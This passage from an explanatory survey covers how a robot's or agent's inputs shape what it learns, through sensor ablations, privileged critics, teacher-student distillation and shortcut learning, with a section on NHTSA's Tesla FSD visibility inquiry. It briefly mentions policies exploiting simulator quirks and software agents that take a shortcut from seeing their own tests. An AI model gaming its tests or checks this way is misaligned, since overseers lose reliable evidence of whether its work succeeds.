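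Kim and Ha also compared two ways of describing a robot's position, one based on joint angles and the other on the location of each body part in space. The learning curves were about the same. The two descriptions contain the same information in different forms, and a neural network seems able to convert one into the other when the conversion is simple enough.

### Losses that make a robot slower or less reliable

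The basic sensors in Kim and Ha's benchmark measure the joints' angles and speeds and the body's tilt, rate of tilt, and acceleration. Every set of inputs worked reasonably well for the pendulum, but on the three tasks that involve moving forward, robots with only the basic sensors learned worst on average. Adding the body's height and linear velocity brought large gains.

This makes sense because those tasks mostly reward forward speed, and a robot with only these sensors can't measure its speed directly. It can partly infer its speed from its joints, or from how its readings change over time. Giving the robots their previous observation and action as well as the current ones helped slightly, and helped most when they had only the basic sensors, as one would expect if memory was filling in for the missing measurements.

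Losing an input can also make training less reliable without lowering the best result. When Yu and colleagues trained the robot to get up using only the five less important types of feedback, one policy performed about as well as the others, but a much smaller share of training runs succeeded. Anyone who looked only at the best run would conclude that joint positions and the direction of gravity didn't matter.

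In *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices on Training Reinforcement Learning*, Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2025) tested every combination of three sensors. A small spacecraft must fly around a larger one and inspect 99 points on its surface. A point counts only if it is in view and sunlit. The agent always receives its own position and velocity. The three optional sensors provide the number of points inspected so far, the angle of the Sun, and the direction of the nearest cluster of uninspected points. The study trained 110 agents, with ten random seeds for each of the eight sensor combinations and 30 more agents to compare reference frames.

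The results below are averages over the middle half of the runs. Success means inspecting all 99 points, and fuel use is measured as the total change in velocity from the thrusters.

| Added sensors | Reward | Success | Points inspected | Fuel (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 83% | 98.7 | 13.6 |
| Count | 3.26 | 4% | 90.1 | 56.3 |
| Sun angle | 7.55 | 16% | 90.9 | 8.2 |
| Uninspected points | 8.21 | 58% | 96.3 | 9.5 |
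| Count, Sun angle | 3.22 | 0% | 85.8 | 52.8 |
| Count, uninspected points | 8.70 | 28% | 92.4 | 4.8 |
| Sun angle, uninspected points | 9.32 | 71% | 98.3 | 3.2 |
| All three | 8.98 | 48% | 96.8 | 5.2 |

The agents with no added sensors completed the inspection most often, even though they had no information about where the Sun was or which points remained. Many flight paths cover the whole surface, and an agent that follows one of them doesn't need information about which points it has missed. But these agents used more than four times as much fuel as those that could sense the Sun angle and the direction of uninspected points. Their flight paths also varied more between training runs, whereas the agents with the two sensors tended to settle on the same outward, clockwise orbit.

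Whether the two sensors are worth having depends on what the designer wants. In the final evaluation, each inspected point adds 0.1 to the reward and each metre per second of fuel used subtracts 0.1. Compared with the agents that had both sensors, the agents without them gained about 0.05 from inspecting more points and lost about 1.04 from using more fuel. The sensors are clearly useful for earning reward, but a designer who cared only about complete inspections would prefer the agents without them.

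The table also shows that agents with no added sensors earned almost the same reward as agents whose only added sensor gave the direction of uninspected points, 8.00 and 8.21. The agents with no added sensors finished 83% of inspections, compared with 58% for the other group, but used over 40% more fuel and took about 75% longer. The inputs influenced the strategy the agents settled on as well as their scores, which bears on the claim that observations are part of specifying a task.

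The inputs don't fully explain this, because the reward also changed during training. The fuel penalty started at a hundredth of its final value and rose only while agents were inspecting more than 90% of the points on average. Agents that learned early to inspect reliably therefore spent more of their training under pressure to save fuel.

When Hamilton and colleagues changed the reference frame so that positions were relative to the agent instead of the spacecraft it was inspecting, success rates stayed between 63% and 74% and rewards barely changed. They suggest the frame could matter more if the agent also had to control its rotation, because converting between frames would then be harder for the network to learn.

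A missing measurement can slow a robot down even when it still succeeds at its task. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation*, Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to remove partly buried objects and ran it on a real 12-ton excavator. It succeeded more than 90% of the time but took about 230 seconds on average, compared with about 100 for human experts. Much of the difference came from the digging. The machine could not detect an object falling out of its bucket partway through a scoop, so the designers made every scoop slow and careful. The delivery cart that stops for every obstacle is a more extreme case, because it lacks the information to tell when caution is necessary and so has to be cautious all the time.

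### Losses that stop a behaviour

Before each scoop, the excavator's policy receives one image giving the depth of the terrain at each point and another marking which pixels belong to the object. With both, the policy succeeded more than 90% of the time in simulation. Kadokawa and colleagues then retrained it with parts of this input missing, five times for each version. With the object's outline but no depth, success was about 20% lower. Replacing the outline with the coordinates of the object's centre lowered it by about another 20%, presumably because a single point doesn't show the object's size or orientation. With depth alone, the success rate was below 10%.

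A bump in the depth image could be a rock or a heap of soil, which is the aliasing described earlier. The reward still included a penalty that grew with the distance between the bucket and the object, so the simulator scored the depth-only policy on its distance from something the policy could not locate.

The same project shows why failure alone doesn't prove that inputs are missing. Kadokawa and colleagues normally trained the policy in stages, starting with an object on a flat surface and then burying it progressively deeper. When they trained it only on the final stage, with both images and the same reward, it succeeded no more than about 30% of the time. Someone who saw only this result might have added sensors, when the problem was that the policy had skipped the earlier stages. The depth-only policy, by contrast, went through all the stages and still failed.

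The four-legged robot also performed badly at trotting and bounding without its key inputs. With only the five less important types of feedback, it reached 11.7% of the full policy's forward speed when trotting and 5.9% when bounding, and 57.3% of the full policy's heading accuracy in both gaits. It still had the clock, so the lack of a rhythm doesn't explain the failure. Yu and colleagues removed the key inputs as a group, so the experiment doesn't show which of them the robot needed most. The robot still received the positions of its feet, which depend on its joint angles, so losing velocity and a direct reading of tilt may have hurt its performance more than losing joint positions. It also received its position in the world, and with a memory it could have calculated its velocity from successive positions.

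The clearest division among walking robots is whether they use vision. Most controllers for four-legged robots are *blind*, meaning that they use no cameras or laser scanners and rely on the robot's sense of its own body. They cope well with slopes, stairs and rough ground. When a foot hits the edge of a step, the robot can detect the step, lift its foot higher and carry on. At a gap, the robot detects nothing until its foot has dropped, and by then it may be falling. Memory, discussed in the previous section, helps only if the revealing observation arrives before the agent has to act.

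Dong and colleagues compared their map-using robot with five blind controllers over three random seeds. Their robot earned far more reward than any of them on gaps, beams and stepping stones. It also came first on slopes and stairs, which blind robots usually manage, so the map seems to help there too, though it isn't essential. Two of the blind controllers came next in both settings. Their critics received a terrain map during training, but the robots themselves never did. This helped, but less than giving the robot the map.

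The six controllers also use different algorithms, so their scores don't isolate the effect of vision. Dong and colleagues' ablation of their own system is a fairer test. Robots had to cross discontinuous ground at 0.9 metres per second, and those without the map, or without an estimate of body velocity, almost never got across. They conclude that crossing is "impossible" without these inputs, which is too strong for velocity. The estimate comes from a short history of the robot's own sensor readings, so a policy with its own memory could in principle form one itself.

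The reward mattered in this system too. Robots that had all the inputs but were trained without any of the three reward terms for careful foot placement crossed less often and travelled less far than any of the robots trained with at least one of the terms. Neither a good map nor a good reward for foot placement made up for the lack of the other.

### Robots that did better with less

Adding the count of inspected points lowered the spacecraft's success rate in every case: from 83% to 4% with no other sensor added, from 16% to 0% with the Sun angle, from 58% to 28% with the direction of uninspected points, and from 71% to 48% with both. In the first two cases, agents with the count also used far more fuel. A perfect learner would never do worse with an extra input, so the count must have interfered with how the agents learned.

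The count did have some benefits when combined with the direction of uninspected points. It halved fuel use and raised the reward from 8.21 to 8.70, though it lowered the success rate. The changing fuel penalty may also explain some of the high fuel use in the other cases. Agents that kept inspecting only about 90% of the points would have spent little or no training time under a high penalty, so they had little reason to save fuel.

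Kim and Ha found a similar input. When they gave the hopper its horizontal position (how far it had travelled), its learning slowed sharply. They suspect that a harmful input has to be misleading enough to dominate early learning but irrelevant in the long run. Distance travelled and points inspected both rise as an episode goes well, so an agent might easily learn to associate them with success, although neither helps it choose its next action. But this can't be a complete explanation, because Kim and Ha also tried a timer, a frame counter and a running total of foot contacts, which also rise during an episode, and none had a noticeable effect.

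In other cases, an extra input improves performance in training but worsens it in use. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained controllers in simulation to make a small four-legged robot trot. One kind of controller received four numbers describing the tilt of the robot's body and how fast the tilt was changing. The other also received the angles of the robot's eight motors. The researchers trained 100 controllers of each kind, picked the three that scored best in simulation, and ran each one on the real robot three times.

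The controllers that received motor angles scored higher in simulation but lower on the real robot. Tan and colleagues think that with 12 inputs, the real robot was more likely to encounter combinations of readings unlike any in its training. When the controllers used the four tilt inputs and were trained with random variations in the simulated robot's physics, the real robot covered more than three metres without falling in all nine runs. Choosing controllers by their simulation scores may have widened the gap, because it favours those that exploit quirks of the simulator, and more inputs offer more quirks to exploit.

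The same robot learned to gallop using all 12 inputs, including the motor angles, so the angles were not harmful in general. It galloped at 1.18 metres per second in the real world, close to its 1.34 in simulation. Trotting may have needed the angles less because Tan and colleagues supplied the basic leg movements as a fixed pattern, and the policy made only small corrections for balance. An agent that learns by copying demonstrations can similarly fail by relying on an input that merely accompanies the right action.

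### Driving with cameras alone

In these experiments, the designers knew which input was missing. On the road, a sensor can stay connected but fail to capture the information that matters, as when a camera points into low sun. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving its driver-assistance software from cameras and radar to cameras alone. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating crashes in poor visibility involving Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. NHTSA set out to assess whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond properly.

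Glare creates an aliasing problem. If an image shows no car ahead, the road may be empty or the glare may be hiding a car, and these call for different actions. A system that detects that its view is poor can reduce the danger by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. Tesla had built software to detect poor visibility, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system.

The regulator now suspects that this software is defective. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the inquiry in March, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's records revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never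 detected it. Tesla's analysis suggests that a later update to the detection software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA (2026) then opened an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the first stage. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall.

The findings are good evidence of the effects of degraded cameras, but not of the effects of removing the radar, because they include no comparison with similar cars that kept it. The nine crashes also can't be converted into a crash rate without a count of the miles driven in glare or fog. Nine may be too low, because NHTSA found that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search for such crashes.

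Tesla may have some of the missing evidence. In July 2026, NHTSA asked the company for any tests in poor visibility from before and after the switch to cameras, and for detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Tesla had until 12 August to reply.

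Tesla says it has since removed the glare problem by having the software work from the camera's direct photon counts. If that is right, the camera was already capturing the necessary information, and a later processing step was discarding it. The fix would then be a change to φ that needs no new sensor. It would help less in thick fog or dust, where light from the car ahead may never reach the camera.

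The human driver can see the road independently but may not be watching it. NHTSA says drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what the system could handle. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

### What decides how much a loss matters

The experiments suggest first asking whether the robot can work out the missing fact from its other inputs before it has to act. If it can't, the next question is whether a single routine works well enough whatever that fact is.

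| Input removed | Task | Effect | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot contact | Walking on flat ground | Little or none | Joint readings, or a clock, make it predictable |
| Height and velocity | Simulated hopping, walking and running | Slower learning | Other readings reveal them only in part |
| Sun angle and direction of uninspected points | Spacecraft inspection | More fuel, but success is still common | One flight path can cover every point |
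| Object's outline | Digging out buried objects | Success below 10% | A rock and a heap of soil can have the same shape |
| Terrain map | Crossing gaps at speed | Success near zero | The foot finds the gap too late |

The effect of losing a sensor depends on the task. Foot contact matters more on stepping stones than on a flat floor. Without velocity input, robots learned more slowly in Kim and Ha's benchmark but almost never succeeded on Dong and colleagues' gaps, where a mistimed step ends in a fall. A designer who tests a reduced set of sensors on easy ground may therefore discard one that the robot will need later.

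None of these experiments proves that a behaviour is strictly impossible. That would require calculating an upper limit on performance, as Majumdar and colleagues did for a robot with a depth sensor. The terrain map experiment probably comes closest, but only for a robot that has to keep up its speed. A slower robot might feel for the edge with a foot before putting weight on it, but Dong and colleagues' robots had little chance to learn this.

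## Information available only during training

When a robot fails without a sensor, either the behaviour has become impossible or training has failed to find it. Most sensor ablations don't distinguish these causes. Terpin and D'Andrea could distinguish them because they chose a physical task that needs no observations once the right actions are known.

### A behaviour that training didn't find

Their agent controls a cylinder about 4 centimetres wide in a tabletop channel of flowing water. Thirty times a second, it sets how fast the cylinder spins and in which direction. The spin changes the swirling wake behind the cylinder, and with it the drag, the force of the water pushing the cylinder downstream. In one task the agent should raise the drag, and in the other it should lower it. The reward at time t is

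rₜ = s(dₜ − d₀),

where dₜ is the current drag, d₀ is the drag at the start of the episode, and s is +1 for raising drag and −1 for lowering it. The two tasks differ only in that sign.

Terpin and D'Andrea trained ten agents per task with a map of the flow behind the cylinder and ten without it. A computer produced the map in real time from camera images of tiny glass spheres drifting through laser light. All the agents received the drag reading, their previous command and the cylinder's measured speed. Each agent learned directly in the water for 60 one-minute episodes, using DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns to predict the results of its actions. The table gives the average change in drag over the last ten episodes, with standard deviations across runs. The last column is for recorded commands.

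| Task | With flow map | Without flow map | Replay with no observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise drag | +25.5% ± 0.9% | +1.8% ± 4.3% | +23.2% ± 2.2% |
| Lower drag | −32.4% ± 1.6% | −31.4% ± 2.1% | −32.1% ± 3.0% |

Without the flow map, all ten agents learned to lower drag well but took about twice as long, and none learned to raise it.

Terpin and D'Andrea recorded the commands of agents that had the flow map and played them back as fixed sequences. Drag rose almost as much as it had when the agents were in control. Even a plain sine wave, which swings the cylinder back and forth at 0.8 cycles per second, raises drag by 26.6%. Agents without the map could therefore have produced this behaviour, but they did not learn it in training. This limit on learning differs from the limit in the weak claim, which concerns only what a policy can do.

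The replays started from settled water, and nobody disturbed the flow. The agents with the map used it both while learning and while running. So the experiment shows that a recording can work without the map, but it doesn't test whether a policy that learned with the map can react sensibly without it.

Terpin and D'Andrea's explanation is that drag usually falls first. It dropped within the first five seconds in 94.4% of 4,918 episodes, and in 96.1% of the episodes where it later rose and stayed up. An agent trying to lower drag therefore earns reward immediately for almost anything it does, while an agent trying to raise it loses reward at first and benefits only if it persists.

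This is plausible, but many of the drops were small. The percentages count any fall of at least about 1% of normal drag. With a threshold of about 6%, only 42.1% of the episodes that ended with raised drag began with a fall. The explanation covers why raising drag is harder, but not why the flow map helps. Perhaps the map shows the wake changing before the drag does, but the experiments don't test this, and Terpin and D'Andrea say they don't identify which part of training benefits. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), which gives extra training information to an algorithm of the same family, notes that a detailed theory of why this works is still missing.

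Three other learning algorithms also failed to raise drag without the map, one of them even after ten hours. But Terpin and D'Andrea do not report running those algorithms with the map, so the algorithms might have failed with it too. The experiment also changed only the sign of the reward. A reward that ignored the first few seconds of each episode might have helped the agents without the map. If so, either a better observation or a better reward would have solved the problem.

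### A critic that receives more than the actor

In the water channel, the policy itself received the extra information. Robot designers more often give privileged observations only to the critic, as Dong and colleagues did for their gap-crossing robot. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The actor receives its ordinary observation and chooses an action.
2. The critic, which also receives the privileged observation, estimates the total future reward to expect from that situation.
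3. The algorithm compares how the action turned out with what the critic expected. The difference is the action's *advantage*.
4. The algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In the delivery cart example, a privileged critic doesn't change what the distance-only cart learns. Suppose the cart is untrained and drives on or stops with equal probability at every obstacle. A critic that also receives only the distance predicts an average return of −5.45. Driving on earns −10 on average, so its advantage is −4.55. A privileged critic also receives the identity of each obstacle. For a carton, it predicts −0.5 and driving on earns 0, an advantage of 0.5. For a person, it predicts −50 and driving on earns −100, an advantage of −50. Averaged over all obstacles, the advantage of driving on is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.55, the same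 as before. The cart still learns to stop for everything because the actor still receives only the distance.

Designers hope that a privileged critic will speed up learning. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, compared mathematical limits on the learning error with and without one. An ordinary critic relies on the agent's memory, which may be the same after two histories that imply different things about the world. This adds error terms that disappear when the critic also receives the state. The benefit should therefore be greatest when the agent's memory leaves out a lot. The proof covers critics that compute a weighted sum of fixed features, not neural networks.

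Giving the critic the state *instead of* the agent's memory causes a subtler problem. Suppose a robot glances behind a box and turns back. The world is the same as before, but the robot now knows what is behind the box and will act differently. The critic must assign the same value before and after the glance, so its estimates give the glance no credit. Baisero and Amato proved in 2022 that such a critic generally biases the actor's training, and that adding the full history removes the bias. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) build on this proof in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, showing that the critic can use the actor's own memory in place of the full history.

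They tested this on a simulated drone that had ten seconds to catch another drone using its onboard camera, with 20 random seeds for each type of critic. In an open arena, drones trained with a critic that received the state and the actor's memory did about as well as those trained with a critic that received only the state. They did slightly better when a wall could hide the other drone, so the bias, though real, had little effect in these tests.

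A critic that received the state, the current camera view and the previous action failed in both arenas, and its drone crashed in almost every episode. The cause is unclear. Louette and colleagues attribute the failure to the critic's lack of memory, but the critic that received only the state had no memory either, and its drone learned to catch the other one. The extra inputs may have made the critic harder to train.

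A privileged critic can work without the full state. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) prove that training stays unbiased with any extra signal that depends on the state, and find that a few well-chosen signals can match or beat the full state. This matters for robots that learn in the real world, where a designer can add a sensor for training but can't read the full state as they could in a simulator.

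*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning for Keypoint Positioning* (Rodrigues, Zeynalpour and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the critic's inputs on a practical task. A simulated robot arm held one end of a cable on a table and had to bring the free end within 3 centimetres of a target. The actor received the positions and velocities of five points along the cable. The critic received either the same inputs or a fuller set, with twelve points and signals that marked clipped commands and broken boundaries. Rodrigues and colleagues also varied whether they described the cable relative to the gripper or to the robot's base, and kept the reward, networks and training settings the same.

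Agents learned faster with the privileged critic and with positions relative to the gripper, and the combination worked best. Using relative positions adds no information, because the actor also receives the gripper's position and could convert between the two. But each of the four versions had only two random seeds, and the comparison shows learning curves without giving numbers for the size of the gain. In the same project, the final success rate of a single set-up had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across five seeds, so two seeds can't establish a small difference.

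### A teacher that knows more than its student

The other standard method uses two policies. A designer first trains a *teacher* by reinforcement learning with access to the full state. A *student*, which receives only what the real robot will receive, then learns to copy the teacher. At each moment, the algorithm records the student's observation and the action the teacher would take in that situation, and adjusts the student to make that action more likely. This second stage does not use the reward.

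The teacher's task is easier because nothing is hidden from it, and the student gets an answer to copy at every step instead of having to discover good actions from a score. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. The students received only the last three observations, but they performed better on all three simulated bodies and took less time to train, even counting the time spent training the teacher. These students practised on their own while the teacher supplied the right action at each step. Students that only watched recordings of the teacher did worse on the dog and the humanoid.

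Copying a teacher can go badly when the teacher's choices depend on information the student never receives. Suppose a teacher can tell people from cartons, and a cart that senses only distance tries to copy it. The teacher drives through every carton and stops for every person. All obstacles look alike to the student, and the teacher drives on at 90% of them, so the student matches the teacher most closely by driving on 90% of the time. Its average loss is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 9.09, about ten times that of a cart that always stops. The loss is this high because copying accounts for how often the student differs from the teacher but ignores how much loss each difference causes.

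Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the two policies the *imitation gap*. They prove that the best a student can do by copying is

π_student(o) = E[π_teacher(s) | φ(s) = o],

which is the teacher's behaviour averaged over all the states that give the student the same observation. The average may suit none of them. If a teacher steers 30 degrees left or 30 degrees right around a pillar, depending on which side is clear, a student that minimises its squared error will steer straight into the pillar.

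Weihs and colleagues give the example of a corridor with a goal at either the left or the right end. The agent starts in the middle and sees only nearby cells. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it. The student is shown "left" half the time and "right" half the time, so it steps at random until it comes within sight of an end. If each end is ten cells away and the student sees one cell ahead, it takes 91 steps on average to reach the goal. Choosing a direction, and turning back if the goal isn't there, takes an average of 19 steps. The student could do this with the same observations, but the teacher never demonstrates it because the teacher never needs to search.

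The same averaging occurs when a language model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small model continued from partial solutions on which it had failed. It recovered a correct answer in 77% of cases when it could see a reference solution, and in 37% when it could not. A student that copies the better-informed version learns its average behaviour across all the reference solutions that might apply, which can make the student less certain.

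### When the student can work out the missing fact

Students often do well despite having less information than their teachers. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) explains when this is possible. The hidden fact has to stay the same throughout an episode, the student's history has to reveal it eventually, and early mistakes must not do lasting damage.

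In one test, one of five levers is correct in each episode. The teacher knows which one, while the student gets only unreliable feedback after each pull. Students that learned from their own attempts matched the teacher in the long run whenever the feedback carried any information. Students that learned only from the teacher's recordings sometimes pulled one randomly chosen lever forever, a choice that is right in one episode out of five.

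This happens because a teacher who knew the hidden fact chose the actions in the recordings, so the student learns to treat past actions as good evidence of that fact. When the student acts alone, its first pull is a guess, but it treats the guess as the teacher's choice and repeats it. Swamy and colleagues call this *latching*. In further tests on simulated control tasks, giving students of this kind their history made them perform worse.

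Randomness in the world can also stop a student from matching its teacher. Song and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which each observation may mislead with a small probability δ. If actions have predictable results, the student can keep narrowing down the state, and it loses only an amount proportional to δ when its window of observations is long enough. If actions have random results, old observations may become useless, and the mismatch with the teacher can grow with the length of the episode. When they added random noise to the humanoid's movements, ordinary reinforcement learning overtook copying the teacher at the higher noise levels.

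### Closing the imitation gap

One remedy is to copy the teacher first and then improve the student by reinforcement learning. This often works, but copying can leave the student with habits that are hard to unlearn. Weihs and colleagues give an example with four doors. The first is worth 1 but opens only with a long code that the agent has to discover. Of the other three, one is worth 2 and two are worth −2, and the good one changes every episode. A teacher that knows the good door always opens it. The student can't tell which one it is, so it learns to open one of the three at random, which earns −2/3 on average. To do better, it has to stop opening those doors and find the code by chance, but copying has taught it never to try the first door.

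Their method, ADVISOR, uses a helper network to judge where copying can work. The helper tries to predict the teacher's action from the student's observation. The student mostly copies the teacher where the helper succeeds and mostly learns from the reward where it fails. ADVISOR did better than copying, reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two across a range of simulated tasks. The cart example suggests a weakness. The helper would predict "drive on" with 90% confidence and would be right for every carton, so copying would look fairly safe in the very cases that teach the cart to drive on. Weihs and colleagues also discuss measures comparing all the states that could produce an observation, which could avoid this problem.

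Another approach changes what the teacher learns from. In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) train two networks to turn the teacher's and the student's observations into a shared code, with nearly the same code for observations from the same moment and different codes for those from different moments. The teacher learns its policy from this code, so it can't rely on anything that the student's observations don't reveal. In use, the student runs the same policy on the code produced from its own observations. The reward must not influence the code, because training would otherwise put the teacher's private information back into it. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) applies the same idea in two test environments.

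Mammadov and colleagues report that their method trains better students than rival methods do, without changing the reward. However, it gives up some of the teacher's advantage, and if the code covers only the current observation, it may leave out facts that a student with a memory could have inferred.

Song and colleagues tried a simpler adjustment, training teachers with more movement noise than the student would face. For the humanoid, this produced substantially better students. A teacher that can't control its movements precisely tends to act similarly in situations that resemble each other, so performance suffers less when the student mistakes one for another. The benefit disappeared when the student's environment had no noise.

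### Learning to look for information

A teacher with full information has no reason to look around, so a student can't learn to look by copying it. Hu, Wang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025), using a simulated robot arm with a wrist camera that had to pick up an object that might be out of view. The teacher knew the object's position and went straight to it. Its student learned to head for the middle of the workspace, which worked 80% of the time and failed when the object was in a corner. With Hu and colleagues' own method, the robot learned to scan the workspace first, which worked 100% of the time.

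Their method uses a privileged critic instead of a teacher. It starts from imperfect demonstrations and then learns from the robot's own attempts. The policy learns to repeat recorded actions, each weighted by exp(A/β), where A is the action's advantage according to the critic and β sets how strongly the weights favour actions with a higher advantage. The critic receives the object's position as well as the policy's inputs, so it can estimate whether a camera movement brought the robot closer to success. The policy doesn't receive the object's position, but it learns which movements tend to help.

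The privileged critic also helped on a simulated task where the object was always visible. Hu and colleagues suggest that an ordinary critic first has to learn to find the object in an image, whereas the privileged critic gets the object's coordinates directly. If so, the privileged critic helped because it received the object's position in a more usable form, not because the images lacked that information.

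*Look Before You LEAP* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that answer questions about images. The teacher is a copy of the model that receives an enlarged view of the relevant part of the image. The student receives the whole image and can use a tool to zoom in. Copying the teacher can teach the student what to answer once it has the right view, but not when or where to zoom in. Students trained this way used the tool less.

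Designers can also directly reward an agent for looking around. In *Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation* (2026), a policy steers both a robot and its camera, and earns reward for each new part of the surroundings it observes. The reward calculation uses a complete map that the policy never receives. Hu and colleagues object that such rewards ignore the task, since seeing the back of a shelf earns as much as seeing inside a drawer that might hold the object the robot is looking for.

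A real robot arm searched for a toy among shelves and cabinets in four tasks. Policies trained with a privileged critic scored between 73 and 92 out of 100 for search quality, compared with 33 to 80 for the same method with an ordinary critic. A hand-written routine that checked every hiding place scored higher than the privileged-critic policies on two tasks, 96 to 81 and 78 to 73, but took about four times as many steps on one and seven times as many on the other.

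## When an extra input teaches the wrong behaviour

The students in the previous section copied their teachers badly because they had too little information. A policy that learns by copying can also fail because it has an extra input, even if that input is accurate.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, ask the reader to imagine a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. Its camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can match the recordings closely by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake even for a pedestrian. If the designer masks the dashboard, the same network has to rely on the view of the road, and it drives well.

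The light is a *shortcut*, a pattern in the inputs that predicts the right action in training but fails elsewhere. A perfect learner would ignore the light, but nothing in the recordings trains the network to do so. A shortcut can leave the training results looking perfect, unlike the spacecraft's count of inspected points, which made training itself go worse. Software agents that see their own tests have a similar shortcut.

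### Repeating the last action

The previous action is an especially common shortcut because people rarely change what they are doing from one moment to the next. Suppose a driver switches between driving and waiting once every 50 steps on average. A policy that always repeats the previous action matches the driver 98% of the time, but it never starts driving if it begins by waiting.

A policy can do this without a record of its actions. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes two well-known versions. In the *inertia problem*, a driving policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the *copycat problem*, a policy that receives a history of observations learns to repeat its previous action. Swamy and colleagues found a closely related problem, "latching", in student policies that receive a history.

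de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of five simulated tasks: a car climbing out of a valley, a one-legged hopper and three Atari games, where it appeared as a small number on the screen. Policies with this input needed many more demonstrations to match policies without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the policy with the extra input was better at predicting the expert's actions in recordings it had not trained on, but it scored lower when it played. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) found similar failures in standard imitation methods, while a method that plans ahead before each action held up much better.

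A driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, cited by de Haan and colleagues, shows the same reversal. Two policies learned to drive in a realistic driving game, and one also received the car's past positions. That policy predicted the recorded driving better (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other policy did and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with the other's 3.4.

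The evidence from robot arms was less consistent. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) notes that some studies found clear gains from giving a policy the arm's own position as well as camera images. Others, including the robomimic comparison of methods for learning from human demonstrations, found that the extra input helped little or even hurt performance.

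### A policy tied to the height of a table

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, isolated one cause of such harm. They took π₀, a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and trained it further on 300 demonstrations of a robot putting a pen into a pen holder, all on a table 80 cm high. The policy also received body readings, the robot's measurements of its own joints and gripper position. They then tested it 30 times at each of three table heights.

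| What the policy received | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body readings, normal wrist camera | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with readings shifted to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The same, with random noise added to the height reading | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| No body readings, normal wrist camera | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| No body readings, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

As the second row shows, the policy succeeded every time once the researchers corrected the readings for the change in table height, even though the cameras still showed a table at a new height. The policy had evidently failed because it had learned to act at particular gripper heights, which worked only while the table stayed where it was.

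The readings were still useful once corrected. At 90 cm, with the same normal camera, the policy succeeded 30 times with corrected readings and only 17 times with none. The readings must have supplied information that the normal camera missed and the wide-angle cameras later provided. Correcting them by hand is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it, because someone has to measure the table. But the result suggests that a robot able to sense the table could use a safer reading, the gripper's height above the table.

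Moving objects sideways had a similar effect. The pen holder never moved during training. When Zhao and colleagues moved it by 5 or 10 cm, the policy with body readings always failed, while the policy with wide-angle cameras and no readings succeeded 58% of the time. Removing the readings also helped on two other tasks. Success at folding a shirt rose from 18% to 83% when the robot's arms were in new positions, and success at fetching a bottle rose from 12% to 78% when the refrigerator holding it had been moved. Two other kinds of policy network gave much the same results on the pen task.

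The strong form of the claim depends on cases like this. At the training height, the policies with and without readings both scored 30 out of 30, so testing only there would have shown no difference. The two policies had learned different behaviours from the same demonstrations because φ determined which regularities each could use. Demonstrations take the place of a reward here, and different ones could also have changed the behaviour, so φ was not the only part of the specification that mattered.

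### The two conditions

Removing the body readings works only if the policy's actions are relative to the gripper's current position, such as "move two centimetres down". The same action is then correct for the same view at any table height. A policy that outputs positions in the room would send the gripper to where the pen used to be. Changes in joint angle don't transfer either, because the same change moves the gripper differently depending on how the arm is bent. Zhao and colleagues tested three of these alternatives without body readings: gripper positions in the room, joint angles, and changes in joint angle. All three succeeded every time in the training set-up but failed every time after the table or pen holder had moved.

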